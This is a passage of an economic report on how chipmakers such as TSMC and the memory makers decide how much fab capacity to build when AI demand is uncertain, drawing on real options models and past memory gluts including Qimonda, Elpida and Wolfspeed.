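Uncertainty raises the value of the next unit of capacity, because the company profits when prices are high and can stop production when they are low. But it adds more to the value of the option to build that unit later. The table gives results from Pindyck's example at one level of current demand. Volatility is roughly the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in demand.

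| Volatility | Best capacity (units) | Share of the company's value that comes from possible expansion | Required worth of the very first unit, as a multiple of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 22% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 67% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 97% | 3.3 |

The multiple in the last column is β/(β − 1). With the settings in Pindyck's example, β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), where r is the interest rate, 5%, and σ is the volatility. By this formula, a company should build a fab that costs $20 billion only if the fab would be worth at least about $37 billion at 20% volatility, or about $66 billion at 40%. Pindyck regarded 20% as typical. Yearly price changes for oil, gas, copper and aluminium had standard deviations of 20% to 50%, and the standard deviations for manufactured goods were somewhat lower.

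At 20% volatility, a company that counted the benefit of leaving capacity idle but ignored the option to wait would build 2.3 units, more than three times the best amount. A company that follows Pindyck's rule expands in bursts, when demand rises above its previous peak, and then stops.

These results depend on the investment being irreversible. Pindyck points to earlier models by Hartman (1972) and Abel (1983), in which uncertainty leads companies to hold more capital. Companies in those models can reverse their investments, so they lose nothing by acting early.

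The result also depends on the return investors require for taking risk. If they require higher returns from more volatile projects, as standard finance theory implies for risks that follow the wider market, then future profits are worth less today, and so is the option to wait. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model* (2020) allows for this and finds that greater volatility doesn't always raise how much a project must be worth before a company should invest. This matters for AI chips because a fall in AI demand would probably come with a fall in the stock market.

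### Long construction times

In the $20 billion example, the company learns the answer within a year and the opportunity is unchanged. Suppose the boom ends on a fixed date, and each year of delay reduces the fab's value in the good case by $8 billion, the cash the illustrative fab earns in a year at full use. If the company learns the answer after one year, waiting is worth $5.5 billion, still more than the $4 billion from building now. If it takes two years, waiting is worth only $1.7 billion.

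A fab takes three to five years to reach full output, so a chipmaker most needs to know what demand will be several years after it commits the money. Another year of sales figures improves a forecast that far ahead only slightly.

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) studies this problem for an electricity company that has to keep up with growing but uncertain demand and can't change its price. Each year the company pays $250 for every kilowatt of unmet demand and $100 for every kilowatt of unused capacity. The paper compares low uncertainty about demand (a standard deviation of 10 megawatts) with high uncertainty (450 megawatts).

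When a plant took one year to build, high uncertainty led the company to start building about a year later. It also built larger plants, 1,270 megawatts instead of 920. When a plant took eight years, high uncertainty led it to start slightly earlier, and the size of the plants hardly changed.

When demand is uncertain, a company that can build quickly waits, because it can fix a shortage quickly but can't easily get rid of excess capacity. A company that builds slowly could be stuck with either for years, so it also has a reason to start early. Bar-Ilan and colleagues proved that, in a special case where future costs count as much as present ones, the reasons to wait and to start early cancel out exactly once construction takes longer than a certain time, so uncertainty doesn't affect the company's decision. With their figures for electricity, that threshold was 0.8 years.

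The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a shortage. Cutting that cost from $250 to $100 per kilowatt raised the threshold to 1.7 years, and cutting it to $10 raised it to 7.2 years. So knowing that construction takes three years isn't enough to decide whether to build early without some idea of what a shortage costs. A foundry that leaves customers short may lose their future business, so its position is somewhat like the electricity company's. A memory maker suffers less because prices rise in a shortage and it earns more on every chip it makes. Long construction times are therefore a weaker reason for a memory maker to build early.

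Economists have disagreed about how construction time changes the effect of uncertainty on investment. In 1986 Pindyck wrote that it would magnify the effect, but Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996), using a standard model of irreversible investment, found that a long delay could reverse it. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified their model so that he could solve it exactly. He found that uncertainty always reduces investment when the delay is short, but that when the delay is long enough, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls. Even in the model most favourable to early building, a chipmaker that is uncertain enough about demand will hold back.

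Sarkar and Zhang (2013) found in *Implementation lag and the investment decision* that uncertainty and long delays, which usually make companies more cautious, may not do so if growth is fast enough or if the company can recover enough of its money through resale. AI chips meet the growth condition better than the resale condition.

All of these models assume that the company knows the odds, but nobody has a reliable probability distribution for AI demand in 2030. Delaney's *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* models an investor who doesn't know the odds and dislikes that uncertainty. In earlier models, such an investor accepts a lower threshold for investing. Delaney found that a delay before the project starts operating can reverse this when the odds are unclear enough, so the investor holds out for better prospects. For AI chips, this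 may be a stronger reason for caution than ordinary volatility.

### Rivals who may build first

Waiting is worthwhile only if the opportunity will still be there. In *Wait and See*, Stokey (2016) says the key feature of projects that investors delay is that each belongs to one investor, or probably will. A landowner can build on a plot next year because nobody else can build on it in the meantime, but a chipmaker that waits may lose future customers to a competitor.

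In the $20 billion example, waiting is worth $9.1 billion if no rival can take the opportunity. If a rival might take all of it during the year, and building now would prevent that, the company should build now when it puts the chance of losing the opportunity above 56%. In Steven Grenadier's 2002 model of competing firms, the value of waiting falls quickly as the number of rivals rises, until firms invest almost as soon as a project covers its cost.

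A company may also build early to keep rivals out, an idea that Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit developed in the late 1970s and 1980. A potential rival may decide not to enter because it knows that a chipmaker with a finished fab will keep running it even at very low prices. The sunk cost that makes a fab risky therefore also helps deter rivals. But extra capacity is unlikely to deter a rival if the owner wouldn't want to use it after the rival entered.

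Competition can reverse the effect of uncertainty. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2005) models two firms that each gain from investing first and also benefit when the other invests. Greater uncertainty can raise the value of leading by more than the value of following, so the firms compete harder to be first and the leader invests sooner. The model may not fit chip suppliers. For example, more HBM capacity makes a foundry's wafers more useful, but the foundry and the memory maker aren't competing to be first in the same market. Competing memory makers mostly hurt each other by building.

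Companies that race to build capacity can eliminate the profit they are competing for. If two memory makers each build the $20 billion fab, and their combined output reduces each fab's value to $32 billion in the good case and $4 billion in the bad one, each company should expect to lose $2 billion.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main parts of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies with high profit margins and large barriers to entry. Under the newsvendor rule, high margins are a reason to build more. But barriers to entry make it safer to wait, especially for TSMC, which has no close rival at the leading edge. Customers who can't buy elsewhere will probably still be there next year, though a long shortage gives them a reason to help a competitor catch up.

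### Building in stages

A company that commits money in steps can get much of the benefit of waiting without the full delay. Saman Majd and Pindyck, in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, modelled projects that earn nothing until complete but whose owners can adjust spending along the way. Ordinary discounted cash flow calculations treat the spending plan as fixed, so they leave out the value of being able to stop.

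Suppose the $20 billion fab consists of a $5 billion shell and $15 billion of tools. The company builds the shell now, learns about demand a year later, and buys the tools only in the good case. If it buys them, the fab still opens on the original schedule. This staged plan is worth about $8.2 billion today, even if the empty shell is worthless in the bad case. That is twice the value of committing everything now and $0.9 billion less than the value of waiting a year if the delay cost nothing. If the delay would cost more than $0.9 billion, the staged plan is the best of the three.

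TSMC faced a choice like this with its second Arizona fab. But a chipmaker has to order tools so early that it may have to decide before it has learned much about demand. Ordering the tools in batches can reduce this problem if the supplier delivers them quickly enough.

### When a loss hurts more than a missed profit

The examples so far treat a dollar lost and a dollar gained as equally important. In theory, shareholders who own many companies care little about risks that affect only one of them. Van Mieghem lists reasons companies still care about these risks, including that bankruptcy and raising outside money are costly, and that some managers' wealth or jobs depend on the result.

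In the $20 billion example, if the bad case also cost the company $8 billion through higher borrowing costs or missing a process node, the expected gain from building now would disappear. Missing a boom can also do lasting harm if customers leave. But managers are easier to blame for a half-empty fab, which everyone can see, than for not building one, because nobody can be sure what the unbuilt fab would have earned. Managers who worry about their jobs may therefore build too little.

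A company can reduce its risk by building less capacity without giving up much expected profit. At $20,000 a wafer and the lower level of uncertainty, the newsvendor rule gives a capacity of 937,000 wafers. If the chipmaker builds 15% less, or 800,000, its expected profit falls by only 4%. If demand turns out to be 400,000 wafers, it loses $1.1 billion in the year instead of $2.3 billion. Van Mieghem found the same pattern in the disk-drive example, where giving up a small percentage of the expected return could cut risk, measured by variance, by a factor of about ten.

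With the smaller capacity, average unmet demand rises by about 60%, from 154,000 wafers a year to 245,000. A chipmaker that is only slightly more worried about losses than the newsvendor rule allows for can therefore leave its customers much shorter of chips, at little cost to itself. The penalty for shortages encourages the chipmaker to build more, but only to the extent that it expects shortages to lose it business.

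### Evidence from real investment decisions

Some early evidence comes from stock prices. Pindyck's model implies that companies in volatile industries owe much of their market value to the chance to expand later. He cites estimates by Kester (1984) for 15 companies in five industries. Existing assets accounted for a fifth to a third of market value in electronics and computers, but more than half in tyres and food processing. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because investors also pay more for companies they simply expect to grow, and electronics was growing fast.

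Pindyck also considered whether managers ignore the option to wait, which would lead them to invest too much. McConnell and Muscarella (1986) found that the market value of manufacturing companies tended to rise when they announced increases in planned investment and fall when they announced cuts. If companies regularly overinvested, investors should have reacted the other way, as they did for oil companies. Pindyck suggested that managers who use the wrong method may still invest about the right amount, because they add an arbitrary margin for risk to the return they require. But the market value evidence would also fit companies that invest too little.

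*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines with the predictions of real options theory. The theory explained both the size and the timing of investments well, while the rule of investing whenever a project's expected value exceeds its cost did not fit the data. Like memory fabs, mines are expensive, hard to resell and dependent on a volatile commodity price. But a mine's owner can leave the copper in the ground for a year and still own it, while a chipmaker that waits may lose its customers to a rival. The mine owners' delays are therefore probably an upper limit on how long a memory maker can profitably wait.

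## How chipmakers judge whether orders are real

To apply the newsvendor rule, a chipmaker has to estimate the range of possible demand. It bases this estimate mostly on orders and forecasts from customers who would rather have too much capacity available than too little.

Perceived demand instability is a supplier's uncertainty about future orders when it commits money to new capacity. It can be high even when current orders are strong. In January 2026, TSMC couldn't make enough AI chips, but when an analyst asked its chief executive, C.C. Wei, about a possible bubble, he said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real.

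### Uncertain, volatile and weak demand

Volatility is how much orders move. If a phone maker's orders double every autumn, they are volatile but not very uncertain, so the foundry can plan for them. AI chips have so far been closer to the opposite case. Orders have risen for several years, but a foundry has no past slump in AI demand to help it judge how bad one might be.

A foundry may build less capacity because it expects less demand or because it is less sure of its forecast, and an outsider who sees only the new capacity can't tell which. In the newsvendor example, at $20,000 a wafer, doubling the uncertainty about demand cut the best capacity from 937,000 wafers to 874,000. Lowering the forecast by 63,000 wafers, with the uncertainty unchanged, would have had the same effect.

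The difference matters because a foundry can reduce its uncertainty by finding out more, even if its customers' plans don't change. In the earlier example of a $20 billion fab with an equal chance of being worth $40 billion or $8 billion, building at once has an expected gain of $4 billion. If the company first made a quick check that is right four times in five, and built only after a favourable result, its expected gain would rise to $6.8 billion.

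A cautious supplier can also underestimate demand. In January TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%, and by October it expected 44%.

### How orders grow in a shortage

Orders to chipmakers swing more than final sales, partly because every company along the chain adjusts its stocks. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars a month, puts one chip of a certain type in each, and keeps two months' stock. If sales fall by 10%, the carmaker needs 90,000 chips a month and wants 180,000 in stock instead of 200,000, so it orders only 70,000 that month. Its parts supplier also keeps two months' stock. The supplier now wants 140,000 chips in stock instead of 200,000, so it orders only 10,000 from the chipmaker.

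If car sales recover the next month, the carmaker orders 120,000 chips and the supplier orders 220,000. Car sales moved by a tenth, while orders to the chipmaker went from 100,000 to 10,000 to 220,000. Real companies adjust more slowly, but in the same direction.

In a shortage, buyers also have a reason to double order, which means ordering more than they need, or placing the same order with two suppliers, and cancelling the surplus later. Suppose four buyers each need 30,000 wafers a month from a foundry that can make 100,000, and the foundry divides its wafers in proportion to orders.

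1. Each buyer orders 30,000 wafers and gets 25,000.
2. Having received five sixths of its order, each buyer asks for 36,000 to get the 30,000 it needs. All four do this, so each still gets 25,000.
3. The buyers repeat the calculation and order 43,200 each. The foundry now has orders for 173,000 wafers and decides to expand to 150,000, which looks cautious.
4. The new capacity opens, and each buyer receives 37,500 wafers a month. After two months they have 60,000 spare wafers between them and cancel their extra orders.

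| Thousands of wafers a month | Real need | Orders | Capacity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage begins | 120 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Buyers inflate their orders | 120 | 144 | 100 | 100 |
| They inflate them again | 120 | 173 | 100 | 100 |
| New capacity opens | 120 | 173 | 150 | 150 |
| Buyers cancel and use up stock | 120 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Stocks return to normal | 120 | 120 | 150 | 120 |

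Utilisation falls to 67% for three months and then settles at 80%, although the buyers' real need never changed. The foundry needed capacity for 20,000 more wafers a month but built enough for 50,000. The unneeded 30,000 are 60% of the new fab's capacity, or about $12 billion of its illustrative $20 billion cost.

The buyers inflate their orders because cancelling costs them nothing. Binding purchase commitments would make them more careful.

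### The shortage and glut of 2020 to 2023

Early in the pandemic, carmakers and makers of consumer electronics cancelled chip orders because they expected a slump, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers, and carmakers couldn't get it back when the economy recovered. Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars sat unfinished for lack of chips that cost a few dollars. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021.

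Customers then double-booked orders to secure supply. Chipmakers expanded to meet these orders, which exceeded what customers needed, and were left with excess capacity and large losses. Intel's $834 million of excess capacity charges in 2023 probably came partly from this glut, and memory makers also lost money that year.

CNAS doesn't estimate how many of the orders were duplicates. Sales of PCs and phones also weakened after the pandemic, so some buyers may have cancelled orders they had meant to keep. In 2021, a chipmaker would have had trouble telling those orders from duplicates until the buyer cancelled.

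Chipmakers also kept spending after the market turned. In 2021 TSMC planned to invest $100 billion over three years, as Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs recalled on the January 2026 call. Judging by its published totals, the company spent about $96 billion from 2021 to 2023.

CNAS puts utilisation of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, some of the company's newest, at around 70% in early 2025. By late that year it was near or above 100%, as TSMC delayed maintenance to get more from its machines. A manager judging by utilisation in early 2025 would have had little reason to order more tools.

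### How TSMC checks demand

TSMC estimates demand from the bottom up, using its customers' plans, and from the top down, using the size of the whole market. The two estimates can differ even if no customer lies. In July 2026 Wei told analysts that he believed every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. If three AI companies each expect to win half the market and order chips to match, their orders add up to 150% of what the market needs.

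So TSMC also questions its customers' customers, the cloud companies. Wei spent much of the three or four months before the January call doing this. He said all the cloud companies he spoke to showed him evidence that AI was helping their business and financial returns. One said AI had brought more users to its social media service. He also checked their finances and found the companies "very rich".

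When TSMC's chief executive asked about electricity, one cloud company replied that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier, and that he should concentrate on making more chips. TSMC still checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and found no serious problem.

By July TSMC was tracking the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States. The company told analysts that the results were good and that the cloud companies were well prepared, according to 张's transcript.

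박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on the same call, adds that TSMC had reviewed the cloud companies' capex and finances, saw no sign of slowing demand, and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. According to CNAS, Wei had said in April that supply could meet demand in 2027, so his view changed considerably in six months.

The checks have so far led TSMC to build more. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company announced a further $100 billion of investment in the United States.

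TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity. CNAS also says TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even when they pay lower prices. This is a sensible precaution if a foundry can't tell which AI orders will last, though it leaves less capacity for AI chips.

### What the checks can and cannot find

Site visits are a good way to find double orders. A hyperscaler can order both Nvidia's processors and chips of its own design for a data centre that has only enough power for one set. TSMC makes both, and from the orders alone they look like two separate sources of demand.

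TSMC can also use power to roughly check the total. Customers told the company that one gigawatt of AI data centre takes about $50 billion of investment, according to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 call. At that price, the almost $700 billion of capex that five large US technology companies planned for 2026 would pay for about 14 gigawatts, if it all went on AI data centres.

TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counts more than 200 gigawatts of announced data centres worldwide but forecasts that only a little over 100 gigawatts will open in the next five years. That is about 20 gigawatts a year, which seems roughly consistent with the spending plans, since other companies and countries are building too. A chipmaker that assumed every announced data centre would open in those five years could plan for twice the demand it will get.

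The checks are much less informative about demand in 2029. A half-built data centre shows that its owner will probably want chips next year, but most of the capacity TSMC paid for in 2026 will open in 2028 or later, and the owner may not have chosen sites for the chips made there. Even a finished building doesn't guarantee an order. Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre, so the owner can leave the building empty rather than buy them, much as a chipmaker can leave a shell without tools.

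The cloud companies also have a reason to sound confident, because they can't get enough chips if TSMC builds too little. If TSMC builds too much, it bears most of the loss, and the cloud companies may get cheaper chips. Their assurances are therefore weaker evidence of demand than the money they have already spent on turbines and buildings.

A bigger problem is that all of these customers are making the same bet. Suppose five equally large buyers each forecast their own needs with a standard error of 30%. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard error of the total is about 13%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because all five buyers rely on the same belief about how useful AI will become, the standard error of the total is about 27%, so asking all five is hardly better than asking one.

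The customers' finances are linked too. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so some of the cloud revenue that reassured Wei may come from businesses that the cloud companies helped fund. Wei said in July that TSMC had not invested in its customers or their customers. Not investing limits TSMC's losses in a slump, but it doesn't make the orders more independent.

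TSMC knows less about how much people use AI. In January, Lu asked how much growth in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, the company's forecast assumed. Wei said he had tried to follow token growth but lost track because each new generation of chips could process so many more tokens. Asked whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, he said he didn't know.

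### What could cut AI orders after a fab is committed

More efficient AI models could reduce the number of chips customers need. If a new model gives the same answers with half the computation and people use AI 60% more as a result, chip demand falls by 20%. If they use it 150% more, chip demand rises by 25%. The economist W. S. Jevons described this kind of rebound in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

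The rebound has been strong so far. CNAS found that growing use of AI had outweighed the gains in efficiency, and that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. Slow growth in supply would also push up rental prices, so the price alone doesn't show how strongly demand responds to lower costs. In October, Wei similarly expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to increase demand for advanced chips by making AI cheaper to adopt. But open models could also push down the prices that AI companies charge, leaving them less money for chips.

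Weak AI revenue is probably the more serious danger, because chip orders can fall even while people use AI more. Suppose cloud companies own 10 million AI chips and replace a fifth of their chips each year. If they also add 5 million, they buy 7 million that year and end it with 15 million. If disappointing revenue leads them to add only 2 million the next year, they buy 5 million, of which 3 million are replacements. Orders fall by 29%, although the number of chips in use still grows by 13%.

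Carpinelli and colleagues see uncertain demand and the need to replace equipment quickly as medium-term risks. They also found that existing data centres were heavily used and that, at the prices of the time, new ones would pay for themselves quickly. Those prices could fall once many new data centres open. CNAS reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. Even $30 billion is small compared with the almost $700 billion that the five technology companies planned to spend, though other companies earn money from AI too.

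박 reports that rising interest rates and doubts about funding were among the market's worries in October, when Asian chip shares fell sharply. If a company borrows the full $50 billion for a gigawatt of data centre, one extra percentage point of interest costs it $0.5 billion a year, only about 5% of the $10 billion yearly cost of the investment when spread over five years. The largest cloud companies could probably absorb this. AI companies that depend on outside money are more exposed, because lenders and investors may refuse to fund them at any reasonable price. If that happened, the cloud companies would lose tenants.

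Data centres may also open late. In April 2026 TechInsights cited a Bloomberg report that up to half of the US data centres planned for that year might be delayed or cancelled. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data centre applications, according to DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*. A company that expects to run short of power has less reason to reserve chips, so chip orders can fall before any building is late.

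On the other hand, CNAS found that the main constraint on AI companies had moved from power in 2024 and 2025 to chips in 2026, and TSMC's teams returned from their site visits reassured. Power delays tend to postpone orders rather than cancel them, but a postponement can still be expensive for a new fab. If the illustrative fab stood idle for its first year, it would miss the $8 billion of cash it earns in a full year.

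Export rules can suddenly remove a group of buyers. In March 2026 regulatory uncertainty stalled Nvidia's sales of its H200 chip to China. Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which it had confirmed orders from OpenAI, Google and other American companies. Wei had already said in October 2025 that AI demand would grow dramatically even without China, according to VectorShift. The episode is good evidence that a chipmaker can cope with losing a market during a shortage, but in a slump there might be no other customers for the capacity.

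Proposals to slow AI development also worried investors in October. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed letting the US government block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. A strict limit on training would reduce orders for training chips. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and three months is short compared with the life of a fab. AI companies would also still need chips to run existing models. A long international pause would reduce demand far more, and TSMC cannot find out whether governments will agree to one by inspecting data centres.

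Weak revenue and more expensive financing are the most likely of these risks to occur together, because investors who doubt AI companies' revenue will charge more to fund them. Both would also affect nearly all of TSMC's AI customers at once.

TSMC has some protection because it has more orders than it can fill, but nobody outside the company knows how many more. In November 2025 Wei put demand for advanced chips at about three times what TSMC could make, according to CNAS. On the July 2026 call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed demand at 3 nanometres and below was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei said only that the gap was very big.

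If demand is 40% above capacity and customers need everything they have ordered, demand can fall by 29% before any tools stand idle. In the double ordering example, orders were 73% above capacity while real need was only 20% above it, so a 17% fall in real need would have ended the shortage. TSMC's new fabs will also fill some of the excess orders when they open, leaving less protection against a later fall in demand.

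## What past gluts did to chipmakers

AI chips haven't been through a glut yet, so the best evidence of a glut's effects comes from other chips, mostly memory. In the 1990s more than 20 companies made memory on a large scale. Today the three main makers are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and CNAS attributes this decline to repeated gluts that bankrupted one company after another. The bankruptcies since 2009 suggest that low prices and idle tools hurt chipmakers, but that a company's debts and access to cash determine whether it survives.

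### The memory cycle

The cycle starts with a shortage. High prices give memory makers the money to build, and several order fabs at about the same time. The fabs take years to open, so prices stay high and the companies order more. When the fabs open, supply jumps and prices collapse. Memory makers then stop building until growing demand uses up the surplus and the next shortage begins. *IFRS Financial Statements 2008* (2008), from the German chipmaker Infineon, describes almost the same sequence. Infineon was losing billions of euros on its memory subsidiary at the time.

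A glut can form even if demand doesn't fall. If the market is short of 100,000 wafers a month and three companies each build a fab for 60,000, capacity will exceed demand by 80,000 wafers a month, although any one of the fabs alone would have been full.

Companies may build even if they see this coming. In this example, two memory makers each produce 2 million wafers a year, with the illustrative fab's price of $20,000 and variable cost of $4,000 per wafer. Each can add one such fab, which makes 600,000 wafers a year and has annual fixed costs of $5.6 billion. Every new fab lowers the price of all wafers by $1,000. The table shows one company's annual earnings before the fixed costs of its older fabs, which it pays in every case.

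| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | $33.4bn | $30.8bn |
| Company doesn't build | $32.0bn | $30.0bn |

The company earns more by building, whatever its rival does. The rival has the same choice, so both build, and each earns $1.2 billion a year less than if neither had. They can't legally agree not to build, and several memory makers paid large fines in the United States for fixing DRAM prices around 2000.

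If a new fab lowered the wafer price by a larger amount, such as $1,600, neither company would gain by building one, because it would lose too much on the wafers it already sells. But a small company that makes only 200,000 wafers would still gain about $2.7 billion a year, since other companies would bear most of the loss from the lower price. Three large memory makers therefore have more reason to hold back than 20 small ones had. IDC (2026), a market research firm, blames the current shortage partly on "deliberate supply discipline" among the major producers.

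### Qimonda, 2009

DRAM prices fell by 85% in 2007 and 58% in 2008, according to a court filing about Qimonda, Infineon's memory subsidiary, that the law firm Fox Rothschild summarised in *A Closer Look at the Qimonda Bankruptcy* (2009). The research firm iSuppli, quoted by Evertiq, reported smaller falls of 51% and 53% per bit, compared with the usual 30% a year. The figures may differ because the court filing refers to particular chips.

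Infineon estimated that memory makers could normally cut their cost per bit by about 30% a year. By iSuppli's figures, a company that began 2007 selling memory at twice its cost would have been selling slightly below cost two years later, even if it had cut costs at that rate.

Customers were still buying more memory every year. Global DRAM revenue fell by only a fifth in 2008 while the price per bit fell by more than half, so memory makers must have sold about 70% more bits than in 2007. Infineon put normal annual growth at 40% to 45%.

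In the year to September 2008, Qimonda's sales halved to €1.8 billion. Its operations consumed €664 million of cash, after generating €995 million the year before. It had €773 million of debt and €421 million of cash, which would have lasted less than eight months at that rate. In November it raised $400 million by selling Micron its share of a joint venture.

In December 2008, Infineon, the German state of Saxony and a Portuguese state bank announced €325 million of loans to Qimonda, but prices kept falling and the company needed more. DW's *Qimonda Insolvency* (2009) cites a report that put the extra need at €300 million, which Saxony refused to help provide. Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009, before it had completed the first loan package. In a statement carried by Silicon Semiconductor, it blamed falling prices and its loss of access to capital markets.

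German insolvency payments covered the staff's wages until the end of March, after which the company would have had to pay them itself. TechPowerUp reports that the administrator, Michael Jaffé, ruled out full production in Dresden because the losses would be enormous. Memory prices had fallen so low that running a finished fab at full scale no longer made sense, which is rare.

### Elpida, 2012

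Elpida was Japan's only DRAM maker. In its bankruptcy petition, which TechPowerUp (2012) reproduced, the company traced its troubles to the industry's expansion in 2006 and 2007. It also blamed the strong yen, fierce price competition and the 2011 floods in Thailand, which reduced demand for DRAM.

Its audited accounts, which appear in Micron's *Elpida Pro Forma 8-K* (2013), separate the book loss from the cash problem.

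| Elpida, year to March 2012 | ¥ billion |
|---|---|
| Sales | 284.4 |
| Net loss | −363.8 |
| Write-downs included in the loss | 229.6 |
| Depreciation and amortisation included in the loss | 121.0 |
| Cash from operations | 30.1 |
| Spending on fixed assets | −65.1 |
| Repayments of loans, bonds and leases | −125.1 |
| New loans, bonds, leases and shares | 103.3 |

Almost all of Elpida's net loss came from write-downs and depreciation, which don't use cash. Operations brought in ¥30.1 billion of cash, but that overstates how well the business was doing, because Elpida was collecting old bills as its sales shrank. Without changes in unpaid bills, inventory and similar items, operations would have used ¥4.6 billion, so the company was close to breaking even in cash.

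Elpida had ¥448 billion of debts in March 2011 and had to keep borrowing to repay old loans. Large loans were due from April 2012, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Elpida begins reorganization in Tokyo court* (2012). The company filed for reorganization in February 2012, while it still had some cash, because it expected to run out soon and thought a sponsor would be harder to find after that.

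### The memory slump of 2023

The glut that followed the pandemic shortage was also severe. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* puts memory inventory in the first quarter of 2023 at 31 weeks. Micron's average DRAM price fell by almost half in its 2023 fiscal year, and the company lost $5.8 billion on sales of $15.5 billion. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won.

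None of the three failed. Micron ended the fiscal year with $13.3 billion of debt but about $10.5 billion of cash and investments, and it could still borrow. Samsung had huge reserves and profits from other businesses.

Memory makers cut production, and Micron and SK Hynix also cut investment. Micron's capex fell from about $12 billion in fiscal 2022 to less than $8 billion in 2023, and SK Hynix cut its own by more than half. CNAS lists the memory makers' cuts among the causes of the current shortage. In 2025 some DRAM prices rose by more than 600%, and Micron's sales for fiscal 2026 reached $133 billion, nearly nine times the 2023 figure. A company that had kept building in 2023 would have had new fabs ready for this boom.

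### Wolfspeed, 2025

Wolfspeed, an American company, makes power chips from silicon carbide, a material that suits electric vehicles. It borrowed heavily to build a fab in Mohawk Valley, New York, and a plant in North Carolina to supply the material. Electric vehicle sales grew more slowly than carmakers had forecast, and Chinese suppliers pushed down the price of silicon carbide wafers. In June 2024, two years after it opened, the Mohawk Valley fab was running at about 20% of capacity.

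When Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy in June 2025, it owed about $6.5 billion, more than eight times its yearly sales. It had about $1.3 billion of cash in March but no realistic way to repay its debt. The settlement cut that debt by about 70% and gave creditors nearly all the shares. One of those creditors was Renesas, a Japanese customer that had paid about $2 billion in advance for wafers. Wolfspeed left bankruptcy in September and kept the Mohawk Valley fab.

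### Does unused capacity kill chipmakers?

Only Wolfspeed fits the simplest account of overbuilding, in which a company fails because its new fab stands mostly idle. Qimonda and Elpida suffered mainly from low prices. Overcapacity reduced all three companies' income, but its effect is hard to separate from that of their other problems.

Debt mattered most for Elpida and Wolfspeed. Elpida began its last full year with ¥112.8 billion of cash and invested ¥35 billion more than its operations generated that year, so with no debts to repay it could have continued for about three years. Qimonda's debt was smaller than its yearly sales, and even without debt it would have run out of cash within about a year unless prices recovered or it raised new money.

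Elpida's chief executive, Yukio Sakamoto, later argued that the company would have become very profitable if the banks had waited one more year. The Shashi's *Filing for corporate reorganisation and the sale to Micron Technology (2012)* partly supports this. In April to June 2013, Elpida earned ¥39 billion on revenue of ¥130 billion. But the same account faults the company for saving too little in good years. In the year to March 2011, Elpida made a profit of only ¥2.1 billion on record revenue of ¥514 billion.

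Exchange rates also make Sakamoto's argument harder to judge. Memory makers sell mostly in dollars, but much of Elpida's cost was in yen. A dollar of sales brought in about ¥118 in 2007 but only ¥80 in 2011, a fall of about a third even without any change in DRAM prices. By the spring of 2013 it brought in about ¥99. Some of the recovery Sakamoto pointed to therefore came from the exchange rate, which neither he nor the banks could have counted on.

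Lagging technology doesn't explain Elpida's failure well, since analysts at the time considered the company technically strong. It was a bigger problem for Qimonda, which had a promising new design but, according to Evertiq, couldn't make the investments it needed to raise productivity. A shortage of cash was at least partly to blame.

State-backed rivals can prolong a glut by staying in the market. South Korean banks, some of them state-owned, rescued Hynix (now SK Hynix) when it nearly failed in 2001. The United States and the European Union judged the rescue a subsidy and imposed duties of about 44% and 35% on its DRAM in 2003. Hynix survived and became the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But Elpida failed despite receiving Japanese government support from 2009, so state backing isn't enough if it ends before the slump.

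There are too few cases to say exactly how much each cause contributed. Still, memory makers went through a severe glut in 2023 without a bankruptcy. A company can therefore protect itself by borrowing less and holding more cash, as well as by following the usual advice to avoid overbuilding.

### Building during a slump

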